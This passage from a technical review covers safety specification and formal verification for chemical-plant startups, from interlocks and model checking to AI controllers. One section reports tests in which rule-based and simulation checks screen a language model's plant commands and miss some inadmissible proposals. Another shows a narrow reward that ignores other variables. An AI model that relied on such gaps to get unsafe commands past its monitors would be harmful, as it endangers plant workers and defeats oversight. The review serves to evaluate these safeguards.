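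Simulations can hide this problem. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant controlled by a language-model system, with 11 protective interlocks that read the true state of the process even when the ordinary sensors are biased. This is a sensible way to study faults in the ordinary controls, but real interlocks have to rely on sensors. *Design and Verification of the JUNO Liquid Filling Control System* (2025) describes a practical alternative, in which the safety interlocks of a particle detector have their own pressure sensors. Separate sensors can also fail, as at Texas City, where the independent high-level switch never sounded.

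*OperAItor* is more realistic about equipment. An interlock can correctly command a vent valve to open fully while a fault keeps the vent from discharging as much as it should. Rules should therefore specify effects wherever possible. "Vent flow above the minimum within ten seconds" is a better requirement than "vent valve commanded open".

For some conditions, the best available answer is a probability. Ordinary probabilistic rules require, for instance, that the pressure stay below a limit in 99.9% of runs. *EvTL* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2022) extends STL so that a rule can refer to the whole distribution of a quantity as it changes over time. The motivating example is a hydrogen explosion during the decommissioning of a nuclear plant. The risk depends on how far the range of possible explosion pressures overlaps the range of pressures the building might withstand, which a single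 limit can't express. The paper tests the method on three connected water tanks. For most plants, estimating these distributions during a startup would be harder than writing the rule.

### Stopping as a transition

Each rule needs a response for when it is triggered, and stopping everything is not always safe. The JUNO system automatically stops pumps and closes valves if the detector's pressures become unbalanced. This is its designated fail-safe action, and it may be right for a vessel being slowly filled with liquid. In a plant with a lit furnace or a reaction under way, closing every valve can trap hot liquid or gas. This happened at Moerdijk, where a protection system closed the gas outlet and the pressure rose further.

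The right way to stop can also change during a single startup. At 10:06 a.m. in Texas City, closing the feed and cutting the furnace fuel would have left about 23 feet of warm liquid in a 170-foot column, with plenty of time to find out why no liquid was leaving. By 1:04 p.m., closing only the feed would not have been enough, because heat was still raising the level. The order of the steps also matters, because the furnace tubes can overheat if the crew stops the pump that circulates liquid through them before cutting the fuel.

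A response therefore needs the same treatment as any other procedure. For the outlet rule, it could be:

1. Close the feed valve and cut the furnace fuel.
2. Keep the circulation pump running until the furnace has cooled.
3. Confirm that the storage tank has room, then open the outlet.
4. If the outlet flow has not started within ten minutes, treat the column as tripped and call an engineer.

Every step of the response can fail, so the review team has to apply the guide words to those steps too. The team also has to decide how the stop ends. At Fermilab, equipment restarts automatically after a temporary stop when the fault disappears, which may suit a small pump. For a column or furnace, an automatic restart is a startup that nobody has checked. A stop of this kind should end only when the plant again meets the entry conditions of the next mode.

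## Testing the rules against plant models and past accidents

A review team can work through a stop procedure on paper, but any valve may stick and any pump may fail at any step, and people soon lose track of the combinations. Software can go through all of them if engineers describe the plant simply enough. This technique is called model checking.

### Every order of four actions

A small example comes from a planning program that Fusillo and Powers described in 1987, as retold by Batres, Soutter and colleagues (2002) in *Operating procedure synthesis*. The plant has a compressor, a heater, a methane feed and a chlorine feed. The crew has to turn on all four without breaking three constraints:

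- The heater must not start while the compressor is off.
- Methane and chlorine must not mix while the system is cold.
- Methane must not be added to chlorine.

Four actions can be done in 24 orders. Only three are safe, because chlorine has to come last and the compressor has to start before the heater, while methane can come anywhere before chlorine. The program proposed one of the three: compressor, heater, methane, chlorine.

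A model checker explores states instead of complete orders. Four items that are each on or off give 16 possible states. The checker starts with everything off, tries each permitted action, and records every new state until it finds no more. Under the three constraints it reaches ten states. In three of these, chlorine is flowing without methane. Nothing dangerous has happened yet, but the crew can't finish the startup because the constraints no longer allow them to add methane.

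A specification therefore has to ask two things, whether the plant can get into a bad state and whether it can always still get to normal running. In the notation that many model checkers use, these are

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\neg\,\text{bad} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,\text{running},$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state the plant can reach" and $\mathbf{EF}$ means "some sequence of events from here leads to".

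Now suppose that the compressor can fail at any time, and that an interlock stops the heater when it does. The interlock looks sensible, since it prevents heating without flow. The checker rejects the design and prints a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation:

| Event | Compressor | Heater | Methane | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew starts the compressor | On | Off | Off | Off |
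| Crew starts the heater | On | On | Off | Off |
| Crew opens the methane feed | On | On | On | Off |
| Crew opens the chlorine feed | On | On | On | On |
| Compressor fails | Off | On | On | On |
| Interlock stops the heater | Off | Off | On | On |

In the last row, methane and chlorine are mixing in a system with no heat. The interlock should also have closed the chlorine feed. An engineer still has to judge whether the sequence could happen, because this model treats the system as cold as soon as the heater stops, whereas real equipment might stay hot for an hour. If so, the counterexample could be a false alarm, or it could show that the crew has an hour to close a valve that no procedure mentions.

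### From a combustion system to a leak test

*Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1983) gives an algorithm for checking a finite-state model against a specification. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the specification and the size of the model's state graph. But the graph can double in size with every on-off variable that engineers add.

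Chemical engineers took up the method within a decade. *Automatic verification of sequential control systems using temporal logic* (Moon, Powers and colleagues, 1992) combined a model of the process and its software, assertions in temporal logic, and a checker that produced a counterexample whenever an assertion failed. The researchers tried it on a simple combustion system and an alarm acknowledgement system. In the same year, *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues) described a way to avoid listing states one by one. A formula such as "the heater is off" stands for eight of the 16 states in the example above, and the checker can work on the formula directly.

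*Verification of a Chemical Process Leak Test Procedure* (Turk, Probst and Powers, 1997) is the most instructive early case for startups. It checks a written procedure that operators carry out by hand to test the gas valves on a combustion system. Leaking valves can let methane into a furnace that is shut down. In the test, an operator traps gas in the pipe segments between the valves, waits five minutes, then opens small tap valves and looks for bubbles. Bubbles show that the segment has held its pressure, so nothing is leaking out downstream. If the bubbles then stop, nothing is leaking in from upstream.

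The first model, in which the main valves could leak in any combination, had 24 on-off variables and 5,944 reachable states, and the check took five seconds. When Turk and colleagues also let the six tap valves leak, the number of states rose to 340,193 and the time to 52 seconds. The results showed that, under the procedure, a leaking tap could make a sound valve look faulty, so that the crew replaced it needlessly. The revised procedure tests the taps first.

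A later model used a single failure to represent both leaks too slow for the operator to notice and operators skipping a segment, since either leaves a leaking valve undetected. Checking the model showed that the procedure would miss slow leaks in three valves, because it tested the other connecting valves from both sides but not these three. In the revised procedure, the operator watches for bubbles starting and stopping at every tap.

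Turk and colleagues also found mistakes in their own model. Some steps overlapped and the checker couldn't tell them apart, so the team rewrote the 17 steps as 24, each with one task. The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that pressure is either atmospheric or higher, and that it evens out quickly through a leak. It also assumes that no valve leaks intermittently, so the revised procedure could still pass a valve that does.

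### Programs that write the procedure

Software that can check a sequence of steps can also search for one. Researchers call this search operating procedure synthesis, and according to Batres and colleagues it began with a 1974 paper by Rivas and others. Japan had particular reasons to be interested because its refineries had to shut down every two years for inspection, and the country's High Pressure Gas Safety Institute reported that 46% of petrochemical accidents between 1952 and 1990 happened during transient operations such as startup and shutdown.

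The simplest approach is to draw every plant state as a point and every action as an arrow, then look for a path from the starting state to the goal. But 17 valves, each open or closed, give $2^{17}$ (131,072) states, too many for engineers to draw reliably by hand. The 1974 program instead worked out the effects of each valve movement as it went. It could not plan a flow that required opening two valves together, and in rare cases it opened and closed the same valves endlessly.

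Fusillo and Powers added the stationary state, which is close to a hold state: an intermediate condition that changes slowly enough for the plant to wait there. They used stationary states to break a long startup into shorter problems and to provide somewhere to retreat to in an emergency. Their 1987 program still had a serious gap, because when its only goal was to start the heater, it would not plan to start the compressor first unless that was also listed as a goal.

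*Automatic Synthesizer of Operating Procedures for Chemical Plant* (Tomita, Hwang and colleagues, 1989) describes a planner applied to the startup of part of an existing ethylene plant. But Batres and colleagues reviewed about 30 years of this research and found reports of only a few systems in industrial use. Errors in the plant model also carry over into the generated procedure. If the model omits a bypass valve, the planner won't close it, and a checker that uses the same model won't detect the mistake.

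Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in 1987, leaves the choice of steps open and calculates which ones to forbid. Engineers supply a plant model and a specification, and mark which events the controller can prevent. It can refuse to open the chlorine valve, but it can't prevent the compressor from failing. If $W_0$ is the set of bad states, the calculation repeatedly adds the states from which an unpreventable event leads into the set:

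$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \{\, s : \text{an unpreventable event leads from } s \text{ into } W_k \,\}.$$

When the set stops growing, the supervisor forbids any action that leads into it. It also forbids actions that lead to dead ends, such as opening chlorine first, and this can require repeating the calculation. The result is the least restrictive supervisor that satisfies the specification. This makes the method attractive for an AI controller, which can choose freely among the remaining actions.

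The calculation can also show that no rule both prevents the hazard and lets the startup finish. In the four-item plant, if a compressor failure always leads to cold mixing before anything can close the chlorine feed, the state with everything running belongs to the forbidden set, and the supervisor would never allow the plant to reach it. The plant would then need a faster valve or a different design.

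### Checking the logic of real plants

*Application of Formal Verification and Falsification to Large-Scale Chemical Plant Automation Systems* (Rawlings, Wassick and Ydstie, 2017) analyses the control programs of two batch units at Dow. One was a wash tank with 236 discrete variables and 22 operating modes, and the other was a reactor with 752 variables and 53 modes.

Writing a full specification for such a unit is about as hard as writing its control program, so the paper's first tests need no knowledge of the chemistry. They check, for example, whether the plant is always in exactly one mode, whether every mode stays reachable, whether any variable can become permanently stuck, and whether deleting a piece of logic would change anything. A small example in the paper shows the kind of fault these tests can find. A batch reactor cycles through resetting, heating, reacting and cooling. To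 leave cooling, the program requires a flag marking the reaction as complete, but it sets that flag only in the reacting mode and clears it afterwards. The reactor therefore gets stuck after one batch, regardless of the chemistry.

The Dow programs were too large to check whole. The practical limit was a model of about 150 variables for each question, so the software replaced distant parts of the program with inputs that could take any value. The resulting model allows more behaviour than the real plant, so if it never reaches a bad state, neither does the plant. If the model does reach one, the plant still might not, and the result is "unknown". At the largest model size, the tests took 44 seconds per variable for the wash tank (about three hours for the whole unit) and 56 seconds per variable for the reactor (about twelve hours).

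At that size the checker found 15 stuck variables in the wash tank and 10 in the reactor. It also determined whether a piece of logic mattered in 46 cases for the wash tank and 54 for the reactor, or about 19% and 7% of such tests if each variable had one. None of the findings was an error in Dow's programs, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds mistakes in working plants.

*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete check from outside the chemical industry. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked the safety program that keeps people out of radiation areas at the GSI accelerator centre in Germany. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. As far as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues know, no organisation had previously trusted another to verify a complete safety program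 of this kind.

GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN group wrote the program, and a separate CERN group checked it. The teams corrected every mismatch they found, but the paper gives no count. Across CERN's projects of this type, the most common problem was that the program did what the engineers wanted but the written requirements left it out.

One of their examples applies directly to a mode map. The original diagram didn't specify which mode a system in manual mode should enter if it receives requests for automatic mode and forced mode at the same instant. The distillation column has the same problem if a trip occurs in the same control cycle in which its readings complete 30 minutes of normal behaviour. Its specification has to give the trip priority.

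The manufacturer hid the code of some building blocks in the GSI program. One of these blocks checks that a device responds to a command in time. The CERN team ran it in the manufacturer's simulator, wrote about 100 lines of their own code to imitate it, and compared the two over six test sequences of 25 control cycles each. The proof for the whole program therefore assumes that the hidden block behaves as expected outside those sequences.

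Sinha and colleagues write that formal methods see limited industrial use because they are difficult, require expertise and manual work, and raise doubts about whether they scale. An outside checking service reduces the need for in-house expertise, but someone who knows the plant still has to say what the program should do.

### Following temperature and level

Model checking works best on things that are on or off. Level, temperature and pressure vary continuously, so they need reachability analysis. Let $X_0$ be the set of possible starting conditions and $D$ the range of disturbances, such as errors in the feed rate. The reachable set at time $t$ is

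$$R(t) = \{\, x(t) : x(0) \in X_0,\ \dot{x} = f(x,d),\ d \in D \,\},$$

and the plant is safe if no $R(t)$ touches the unsafe region. A simulation follows one path through this set, while reachability analysis tries to enclose all of them.

The column's filling mode allows 25 minutes and 21 cubic metres. A simulation with an empty column and a feed of exactly 50 cubic metres an hour ends at 20.8, just inside the limit. But suppose that up to 1 cubic metre remains from the last run and the feed can be anywhere from 48 to 52. After 25 minutes the column then holds between

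$$0 + 48 \times \tfrac{25}{60} = 20.0 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + 52 \times \tfrac{25}{60} = 22.7$$

cubic metres. The timer alone doesn't enforce the limit on contents. Shortening it to 23 minutes does, with at most 20.9 cubic metres.

Most plant equations are not this simple, so software calculates a larger shape that is certain to contain the reachable set. If this shape doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the proof is complete. If it does, the plant may still be safe, because the reachable set itself may lie outside the unsafe region. The shape tends to grow at each time step, so checks of long startups are often inconclusive.

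Startups make this harder because the equations change as the column fills, then warms as a liquid, then boils. The moment of each change is uncertain, so the analysis must track possible states in which the column is already boiling alongside others in which it isn't. Rawlings and colleagues point out that for systems mixing continuous change with discrete switches, the reachability problem is decidable only in a severely restricted class. Outside that class, no algorithm is guaranteed to give an answer in every case.

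Temperature changes very fast in a nearly empty vessel. Heat that warms 14 cubic metres of liquid by 30 °C an hour would warm 1 cubic metre by 420 °C an hour, ignoring the steel and any boiling. A small uncertainty in the amount of liquid therefore causes a large uncertainty in its temperature. Once the liquid boils, bubbles swell it, so the level no longer shows how much liquid the vessel holds, as happened at Texas City. Valves also pass much less of a liquid-vapour mixture than of liquid.

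A formula for reaction speed that was fitted to steady running may also be badly wrong during startup, which covers a much wider temperature range. If a reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C, its speed changes by a factor of four across the 140 to 160 °C permitted in steady running, but by a factor of about 8,000 (13 doublings) between 20 and 150 °C.

### When to believe a simulator

Dynamic simulators calculate one run at a time instead of enclosing every possible path, so they can include much more detailed physics. A simulator must still match the plant in the mode engineers use it for. Agreement during normal operation is weak evidence that it will match during a startup, because the runs compared may not have included an empty vessel or the onset of boiling.

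A model can pass an early test and then become less accurate, as the Texas City accident shows. In the simplest plausible model, feed enters at a constant rate, nothing leaves and the density never changes, so the liquid level rises 38 feet an hour from 13 feet at 9:51 a.m.

| Time | Simple model (feet) | CSB's reconstruction (feet) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 | 98 | 10 |
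| 12:42 p.m. | 121 | 140 | 19 |

The model closely matches CSB's figure at 11:16 but then underestimates the level by more and more as the liquid warms and expands, so a comparison at 11:16 alone would miss a dangerous error. CSB's figures are also calculated, because no instrument in the column measured levels above 9 feet. Missing measurements like these can leave operators without warning, and they often also prevent a plant's own records from validating a startup model. Engineers may have to fit extra instruments for a few startups, such as pressure gauges at the top and bottom of the column, and use the difference between their readings to calculate the weight of liquid between them.

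The published checks described above don't help much with this question. Turk and colleagues justified their treatment of leaks with gas-flow equations, not measurements, and Rawlings and colleagues left out the process dynamics. The CERN team compared its code with a simulator of the controller, not a physical process.

Anyone who claims that a simulator is valid for startup should therefore name the modes it covers and compare its results with startups that were not used to tune it. The comparison should include the timing of events and the highest and lowest values reached, because averages can hide a short, dangerous peak. Validating the simulator's response to faults is even harder, since a plant may have no record of cooling failing halfway through a startup and nobody will cause such a failure deliberately. Engineers can simulate such failures under a range of assumptions. For Texas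 City, a rule that stops the feed in time whether the liquid level rises at 38 or 50 feet an hour is much more convincing than one that works only at 38.

### Replaying an accident

Engineers can test the rules without a plant model by using the log of a real accident. A monitor can check a system while it runs or check its log afterwards (Khlaif and Khairullah, 2022, *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems*). To replay an accident, engineers feed the log to the monitor in time order and note when each rule fires.

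The monitor must receive only the data the plant's computers had at the time, including the wrong readings. For Texas City, that means the level instrument's 11:50 a.m. reading of 88%, not the 98 feet that investigators later calculated. Engineers can use the calculated level to score the result. They work out how much time remained when a rule fired and compare it with the time needed to stop the feed and remove the heat.

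Each test of a rule has three possible results: the rule fires in time, it doesn't, or the monitor lacks the data to evaluate it. A replay of Garyville would give the third result for the ejector's valve if the valve had no position signal, which would reveal a gap in the instruments. Many accident reports contain only a few paragraphs of narrative and no log. These can test rules about the order of steps but usually not rules about rates.

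The test should also include safe startups, because a rule that always fires will catch every accident. The Texas City rule that distrusts high level readings would look much better if the test left out safe startups.

Once a rule stops the feed at 10:06 a.m. in a replay, the rest of the log is no guide to what would have happened next, because it comes from a plant that kept on filling. Testing whether the stop would have worked, with the furnace hot and liquid still circulating, requires the simulator.

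### Rules written with the answer in view

Anyone who writes rules after studying an accident, as was done for Texas City, can choose deadlines and thresholds that make the rules fire in time. Even rules unrelated to the cause will look good if there are enough of them. If each of 20 rules independently has a 20% chance of firing before a given accident for some irrelevant reason, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%.

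The remedy is to hold some accidents back. One group writes the rules from a first set of accidents, then freezes them, along with every threshold and the list of signals that each rule reads. A second group tests the frozen rules on accidents the first group hasn't seen. The groups also need to agree beforehand on what counts as catching an accident, because hindsight can bias the scoring. For example, the column's purging mode requires the feed to be closed. In the Delaware City fire, an operator opened a valve that supplied mostly butane. If the frozen rule covered only the main feed valve, the fire counts as a miss, even if the scorers later decide that butane is a feed.

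When a rule misses an accident held back for testing, the writers should fix the rule. They then need a different held-back accident to test the new version, because they used the first one to make the fix.

It is hard to find accidents that the rules' writers don't already know, since almost everyone in process safety has studied Texas City. A company's unpublished near misses make better tests, as do accidents that happen after the rules are frozen. For example, someone could have written a rule about the reactor's pressure after the 2015 explosion at Torrance and tested it on the 2018 explosion at Superior. The Superior refinery lacked instruments for monitoring its steam barrier, so the test might have been inconclusive. Even a clear success would have been weak evidence that the rule worked for other equipment, because both explosions involved catalytic cracking units.

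The number of held-back accidents will also be small. If the rules catch eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from 44% to 97%, even if the ten are a fair sample.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the rules have passed all these tests and a controller then completes many startups without an accident. If each startup has the same independent probability $p$ of failure, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

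$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Thirty startups without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 startups with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

The unit at Texas City started up 19 times in five years. At that pace, 3,000 startups would take nearly 800 years. The 18 startups before the accident all ended without an explosion, but that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as 15%. Pooling the records of 100 units would cut the 800 years to eight, provided the units had similar equipment, instruments and starting conditions. Even a hundred restarts after planned shutdowns would be weak evidence about a restart after a trip.

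A simulator can run 3,000 startups overnight, but the bound then applies only to the simulated plant. The runs must also differ in ways that could affect the result. A controller that always does the same thing in the same conditions will either pass all 3,000 identical runs or fail them all, so they count as one test.

Simulation is more useful for faults that are too rare to wait for. Suppose cooling fails in one startup out of 500. A record of 3,000 startups would contain about six such failures, and even if the controller handled all six correctly, it could still mishandle up to 39% of cooling failures in general. If engineers instead force the fault in 60 varied simulations and the controller handles every one, that bound falls to 5%. Multiplied by 1 in 500, this means the controller would mishandle a cooling failure in at most about 1 in 10,000 startups. The calculation depends on the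 1 in 500 figure and on the simulator correctly modeling what happens when cooling fails.

A change to the controller's software restarts the count of successful startups, unless engineers can show that the change can't affect how the controller handles a startup. If developers retrain the controller every year, they would have about four real startups with each version on a unit like the one at Texas City. Even if all four succeeded, the failure rate could be just over one half.

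## What an AI controller may decide during a startup or shutdown

Since a handful of startups can't prove a controller safe, engineers can instead restrict what it decides, then check the restrictions. There are four main arrangements, from least freedom to most:

1. conventional sequence logic, with no AI
2. AI that tunes ramps and setpoints inside a fixed sequence
3. AI that chooses the next step from those a monitor permits
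4. AI that plans the sequence itself

### Sequence logic with no AI

A startup can be automated without any learned software. The International Society of Automation's ISA-106 technical reports cover automating procedures in continuous plants. Under ISA-106, a task consists of a command, the resulting action and a check that it worked. For the illustrative column, the logic would command the steam valve to 20%, wait for it to move, and confirm that steam is flowing before going on. A company can automate the whole procedure or leave some steps to people.

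Engineers have to specify each step's permissive and deadline, and the response if the check fails. The logic has a finite number of states, so a model checker can often examine all of them before the plant starts.

Sequence logic fails when the plant is in a condition that nobody wrote a branch for. It may halt, or it may carry on because the few conditions it checks happen to be true. It also repeats any mistake in the written procedure, such as the two misordered steps at the alkylation unit.

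### Tuning the numbers in a fixed sequence

A fixed sequence still contains numbers that someone has to choose, such as how fast to raise the feed. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) let an AI choose them for a simulated reactor that makes polymer in batches. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score called the reward. The recipe had three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, including feed ramps, temperature setpoints and controller settings. The AI set each number when the sequence reached it, and conventional controllers then ran the phase.

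For comparison, Brandner and Lucia trained 288 versions of an AI that controlled the feed and the heating and cooling water directly. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke the process limits in fewer than 5% of the recorded states, the better one in 1.5%. The AIs that tuned the recipe broke no limits in their 50 batches, which on average finished more than an hour sooner than batches run with a recipe tuned by hand.

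The structure of the recipe clearly helped. But the tests used the same simulated reactor as the training, and 50 batches without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. A batch also differs from the startup of a continuous plant, although both involve ramping up feed and controlling heat.

For this arrangement, the specification gives a range for each number. If engineers can show that the sequence is safe for every value in the ranges, they don't have to understand how the AI chooses. For example, a specification might let the AI heat the column at 15 to 25 °C an hour. Warming it from 20 to 150 °C at the slowest rate would take 8 hours 40 minutes. The mode map allows only 8 hours for heating up, so the lower bound has to be at least 16.25 °C an hour.

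Checking combinations of values is harder. Testing every combination of just the lowest and highest values of 14 numbers takes $2^{14}$, or 16,384, simulated runs, and a dangerous combination may lie between those extremes. The AI can also choose a sensible value at the beginning of a phase and be unable to change it when conditions change. It also can't correct a sequence whose steps are in the wrong order.

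### Choosing from the permitted steps

In the third arrangement, the monitor computes a set $A(s)$ of permitted actions for each plant state $s$, and the AI picks one. If engineers can show that every choice in $A(s)$ is safe, the result holds for any controller, including one that developers retrain every year. After a trip, for example, the column's mode map lets the AI choose only between a hot hold and draining.

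Language models are a natural candidate for this job because they can use written descriptions of faults. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), language-model agents (programs that use a language model to choose actions) generate routes through a state machine of operating conditions. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking a recovery's change of mode symbolically and its new setpoints within the mode by simulation. Software can do the symbolic check because the permitted moves between modes form a graph.

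The specification now needs the full mode map, the permissives and a rule about progress. Even then, a controller can make a series of choices that are each permitted but bad in combination. For example, the column's map allows a 24-hour hot hold and a return to heating up. A controller that kept alternating between them could leave the same hot liquid in the column for weeks without exceeding the limit on any single stay. The time limit therefore has to cover the total time since the column last ran normally, and the specification should also limit the number of attempts.

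### Planning the sequence

A planning AI can propose a procedure that nobody has written. In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2019), a planner uses rules from manuals to decide which equipment to adjust and in what order, and a reinforcement-learning agent then finds the values for those adjustments by trying them on a simulator. The operator receives the procedure with the reasons for it and decides whether to use it.

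The test was much simpler than that design. In a simulated vinyl acetate plant, the pressure of the ethylene feed rose by 20%. The researchers did the planner's job by hand, choosing a single setpoint that the agent could change once a minute. The agent returned the pressure in a vaporizer to normal within a few minutes, while the standard controller had still not done so after 30 minutes.

The reward in that test shows why a planner needs a separate safety specification. If $s_t$ is the pressure reading and $\sigma$ its normal value, the agent received

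$$\max(0,\ 1 - 50\,|s_t - \sigma|)$$

at each step. The normal value was 0.784, so any reading above 0.804 or below 0.764 earned zero. A pressure slightly outside that band and one high enough to burst the vessel scored the same, and no other variable counted at all. This was adequate for an experiment on recovering one pressure, but a planner with more valves could have done damage elsewhere without losing any reward.

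In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), a language model proposes corrective actions for a simulated plant with four tanks and a nine-step control sequence. The software tests each proposal in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant, and applies it only if it passes written rules. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that adjust a simulation in repeated cycles. Its evaluation was qualitative, so it shows that the approach can work but gives no failure rate.

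If the AI plans its own steps, the specification has to cover every dangerous state the equipment can reach, because the AI may use a combination of valves that no procedure has included. Engineers can check each plan from its starting state before it runs, but they can't check every plan the AI might produce later. If the plant changes during a check, they have to repeat it.

### Five ways to check a language model's commands

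The most detailed test of language models as plant operators is *OperAItor*, which simulates a reactor and distillation column making acetone. At each decision, a model can submit up to three commands, such as changing a setpoint, cutting the feed or starting a spare pump, but it can't bypass an interlock. Of the 20 fault scenarios, 18 end in a plant stop if nobody intervenes.

The paper compares five ways of checking the commands before they reach the plant. The written rules in the table require each proposal to cite evidence from a trusted log, name the hazard, and fit the operating mode and the procedure. The simulation predicts how the plant will behave over the next 30 minutes. Each number is the count of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

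| Check on the commands | GPT-5 nano, deciding every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding after new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond valid format and range | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven or eight stops whichever check was used. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The large improvement for Llama, the smallest model, is less likely to be chance, but it may not have come from blocking bad commands. When a single pump failed, Llama without a check did nothing. With the written rules, it started the spare within two and a half minutes, perhaps because filling in the required record led it to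 a useful command. Both authors also helped develop the framework behind these rules.

A second opinion from the same model was the least reliable check. It let through some commands that led to a stop and rejected others that might have prevented one. In a separate test, the rules blocked only 12 of 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible.

Some of the models' mistakes were worse than doing nothing. When a drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano, running without a check, lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. In another scenario, repeated cuts to the feed and changes to a pressure setpoint emptied a drum elsewhere in the plant, and the plant stopped after the original fault had ended. In tests on selected failures, giving the models more information about the process did not consistently help.

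Every scenario begins with a running plant, which is the main limitation for a startup specification. The rules cover three modes (normal, upset and emergency), none of which is for startup. The simulation ends when the plant stops, so the restart appears only as a $15,000 charge.

### Trials on real equipment and in nuclear control

One trial took place on real equipment during a transition. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) summarises earlier work by the same researchers on a methanol column that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators. One agent estimated the column's internal state, another planned how to change the purity of the product, and a third corrected the plan as measurements came in. The column still operated adequately when the team sprayed it with water to imitate heavy rain. However, the column was already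 running when the trial began, and the researchers, some of whom worked for the electronics company NEC, were evaluating their own system.

The best-known industrial deployments are in Japan. The control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced in 2022 that an AI had controlled a distillation column for 35 days. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks have announced continuous AI operation of a butadiene extraction unit. These are the companies' own claims, and they concern units that were already running.

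Nuclear research comes a little closer to startup. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an AI to position the control drums of a small reactor so that the chain reaction just sustains itself, as every reactor startup requires, and power is spread evenly across the core. The AI found the positions for fuel of different ages, using a fast approximation of the reactor model, but finding them is only one part of taking a cold reactor to power. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) deals with load-following, in which the reactor's output rises and falls with demand. Recent reinforcement-learning work is mostly of these kinds, according to the literature review in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025).

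*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Machalek and colleagues that applied reinforcement learning to reactor startup. The survey treats this as a problem of choosing setpoints to meet economic goals, which is close to the second arrangement.

| Work | What it covered | Setting | Who makes the claim |
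|---|---|---|---|
| Brandner and Lucia | Whole batches | Simulation | University researchers |
| Kubosawa and colleagues, 2019 | Change in feed pressure | Simulation | Researchers, some from NEC |
| Kubosawa and colleagues, column trial | Change in product purity | Real training column | Researchers, some from NEC |
| *OperAItor* | Faults in a running plant | Simulation | University researchers |
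| *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* | One part of a reactor startup | Approximate reactor model | Researchers, including a national laboratory |
| Yokogawa and JSR | Steady running | Real plant | The companies |
| ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Unit already running | Real plant | The companies |

None of the trials in the table covers a complete startup of a real plant.

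### Why learned controllers are weak at startups

A column that runs for four years after a two-day startup produces about 2.1 million minutes of data, of which 2,880 come from the startup. Those 2,880 minutes are a single example, because the data from each minute depends on what the crew did before it.

Data from normal running are a poor substitute for data from startups. The column's existing controllers keep its temperature between 140 and 160 °C by adjusting the steam, so the log shows the steam flow varying while the temperature barely changes. A program that looks for correlations could therefore underestimate the effect of steam on temperature. Relying on that estimate during heating up, when the temperature has to rise by 130 °C, would be a serious mistake.

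The log also leaves out much of what people do by hand. For example, in every recorded startup, a field operator might have drained water from the steam line before anyone opened the steam valve. The drain has no sensor, so the log shows only that opening the valve went well. A controller trained on that log will open the valve whether or not anyone has drained the line. If no one has, the steam can drive the trapped water along the pipe hard enough to break the pipe.

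An AI controller can also learn unsafe practices by copying experienced crews. For example, a program trained to imitate the successful startups at Texas City would have learned to overfill the column.

Training a controller by trial and error on the plant itself isn't realistic. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) note that this would need prohibitive amounts of data because an untrained controller starts out acting at random. They suggest training on a model first. They attribute the slow industrial uptake of reinforcement learning mainly to its inability to respect limits. Many methods keep a quantity within its limit only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. If the limit is 160 °C, for example, two runs that peak at 140 °C and 175 °C meet it on average,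 at 157.5 °C, even though the second may have ruined the column.

A simulator can generate any number of realistic startups if it is accurate for an empty or cold plant. Even then, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) found in *PC-Gym* that learned controllers performed worse on simulated processes than a conventional method that calculates its actions from an exact model.

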